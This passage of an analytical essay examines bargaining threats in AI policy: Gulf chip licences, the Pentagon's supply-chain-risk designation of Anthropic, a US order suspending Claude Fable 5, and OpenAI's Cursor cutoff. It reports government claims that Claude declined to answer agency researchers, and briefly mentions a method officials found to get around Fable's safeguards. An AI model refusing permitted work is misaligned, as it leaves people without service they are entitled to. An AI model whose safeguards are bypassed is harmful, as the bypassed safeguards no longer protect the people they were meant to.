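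G42 sold its Chinese holdings and removed Huawei equipment to make its partnership with Microsoft possible. Then, in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to tighten safeguards against the diversion of American technology and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

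Supporters of these deals, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the Gulf would turn to Huawei if the United States refused to sell it chips, but Huawei could not have supplied nearly as many. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. The next month, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering Gulf customers only a few thousand chips of an older model. By comparison, Reuters had reported in May that a preliminary agreement could let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

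The outside option principle implies that Huawei's offer should improve a Gulf state's deal with Washington only if Washington believes the offer beats the American one. A host country therefore gains from keeping its Chinese contacts visible, as long as it does not lose the licence because of them. The United States also tried to make Huawei's offer less attractive when the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using the company's Ascend chips could break American export rules.

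In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its non-binding declaration, and Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026. If the members coordinated their export rules, a host country in a dispute with Washington would find it harder to buy from another member. The group could also help its members replace Chinese minerals, including members that contributed little to new mines.

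Membership in such a group does not guarantee access to chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access applied to Singapore despite its membership. A country that gives up its Chinese suppliers to join has less protection if Washington later changes the terms.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also bargain with developers over how governments may use AI. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American companies each signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon later wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable, and for mass surveillance of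 Americans, which it regarded as a violation of fundamental rights.

If the talks had simply failed, Anthropic would have lost the contract and the Pentagon would have bought from someone else. The Pentagon threatened to do more. Amodei said in a statement on 26 February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of its products. He said it had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove its limits. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

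Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. He issued the formal decision on 3 March.

The government said it was worried about reliability. In court it cited an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers, and a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about its limits.

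The courts disagreed about the designation, which the government had based on two laws. In August a California judge ruled that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one, because that law did not require the company to have a hostile motive. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win in only one court to put contractors at risk. In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider.

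The California ruling comes close to the theoretical distinction between leaving and threatening. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, a newsletter article by Popular AI (2026), summarizes the ruling as letting the Pentagon reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not use powers outside the contract to punish the company. A customer that buys elsewhere is using its outside option, but if it also tells other firms to stay away, it is making the seller's fallback worse.

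The threat was less damaging to Anthropic because it had other customers. Public use of Claude surged after the dispute, although contractors became more cautious. The Pentagon could carry out the threat more easily because it could turn to other developers. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the night of Hegseth's announcement, and by 1 May the Pentagon had reached agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use AI in classified systems. But the Pentagon had not replaced everything it gave up. A group of 17 former national security officials noted that it was still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills.

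The Pentagon might still have had a reason to carry out a threat that had failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it lost 3 units by excluding Anthropic, but eight other suppliers each conceded half a unit more in response. The Pentagon would gain 4 units from them, for a net gain of 1. The former officials feared this kind of effect, arguing that developers would hesitate to set safety limits if the Pentagon could punish them for doing so.

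It is hard to tell whether that happened. OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds close to what Anthropic had wanted. But the contract also allowed "all lawful purposes", so the two companies' terms may have differed more in practice than in their public descriptions.

### The letter about Fable 5

Anthropic had another dispute with the US government while the first was still in court. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the company had to block all customers from both models to be sure of complying. Its other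 models remained available.

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

The government said much less in public. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that a US official confirmed the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The government may have had another motive. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* relays a Semafor report that the White House was partly worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials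 had not mentioned this when they discussed the controls.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. The order had stopped sales immediately, but by Anthropic's account the letter did not offer to restore access in return for a particular concession. Without such an offer, the order was a restriction rather than a threat, though it still gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, whereas it had called the Pentagon's designation retaliation.

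The order may have affected other developers more than a fine on Anthropic would have. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Rep. Liccardo wrote that the order appeared to be a significant new use of the department's export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Any developer with foreign customers now had to consider that the government could make it withdraw a model within hours. That risk worsens a developer's fallback in later talks, even if no official mentions it. Competitors could also win customers from Anthropic while Fable was unavailable.

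### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Developers can also withhold models from each other. In August 2026 Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the start-up that makes Cursor, a coding tool that let programmers choose between models from several developers. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply new ones before then.

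OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would obey OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel the contract after Cursor changed hands, and it might have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. It gave notice with the latest possible end date, which kept its right to leave and gave it about eleven weeks to negotiate. The notice at first looked like a decision to leave because OpenAI did not say what SpaceX could do to keep the models.

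Cursor had alternatives. Its chief executive said that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 per cent of user traffic, and Musk said that he "couldn't care less", according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*. Within hours, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude on Cursor. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models on Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. But the 5 per cent may understate what SpaceX stood to lose, because some customers might have left for a tool that offered every model.

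OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off. It extended access on 12 November, and the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December that gave both sides something they had lacked in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the tool, by then called Grok Build, would offer OpenAI's latest models, including Astra. OpenAI said it had obtained stronger protections over how customers could use its models and their outputs.

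The companies did not disclose the financial terms or describe the protections in detail, so it is uncertain how much the threat contributed. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to rent data centres to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly already paid SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If SpaceX hoped for a similar deal with OpenAI, the two companies had more to gain from an agreement than the traffic figure suggests.

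### Matching without a threat

The companies' pledges on outside evaluators in September 2026 do not seem to have involved a threat. Anthropic committed to Amodei's first step, giving evaluators employee-level access, without making this conditional on what anyone else did. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Musk posted "Dario is right", which is not a commitment by any company.

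Anthropic could still have changed OpenAI's incentives by admitting evaluators first. Suppose that admitting evaluators leaves a company 2 units worse off, mainly through lost secrecy, and that being seen to lag behind a competitor on safety leaves it 3 units worse off. OpenAI would not admit evaluators on its own, but it would do better to match Anthropic once Anthropic had done so. This resembles the go-it-alone power that Gruber described, except that OpenAI may also have wanted evaluators for its own reasons.

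Neither company said publicly that it would withdraw if the other broke its word. Such a threat would have made the pledges more like a pacing agreement, in which each side keeps its promise partly because the other can stop keeping its own. But the threat might not have been credible, because withdrawing would have removed a safety measure that both companies said they valued.

### Who had alternatives, and who benefited

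| Dispute | Who could replace what one side withheld | Who else could gain |
|---|---|---|
| US threat over digital rules | Few suppliers could replace American AI chips | American technology companies, if the EU weakened its rules |
| Gulf chip licences | Huawei, in small quantities | Nvidia and American cloud companies |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Other developers for the Pentagon, other customers for Anthropic | Developers that took over the Pentagon's business |
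| Fable 5 order | Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models | Competing developers |
| OpenAI and Cursor | Claude and other models | Anthropic |

An alternative protected the target best when it was available immediately. Cursor could offer its users Claude the day OpenAI gave notice, whereas a Gulf state would have had to wait for Huawei to make more chips. The EU, by contrast, was able to resist mainly because it was a large customer and had threats of its own.

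In most of these disputes, rivals stood to gain when the talks failed, whereas in the earlier model with three or more parties, a bystander gained when a threat succeeded because it shared in the resulting agreement. Anthropic could win business on Cursor only while OpenAI's future there was in doubt, and other developers took over Pentagon work because Anthropic and the government did not agree. A developer that threatens to withhold its model therefore risks helping its competitors grow, which gives it a reason to settle quickly.

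The American threat against Europe is closer to the theory. Google and Meta would have benefited from weaker EU rules, while American chip makers and importers would have borne much of the cost if Trump had carried out his threat. Companies in Google and Meta's position can press a government for threats more freely than they would if they had to bear that cost themselves.
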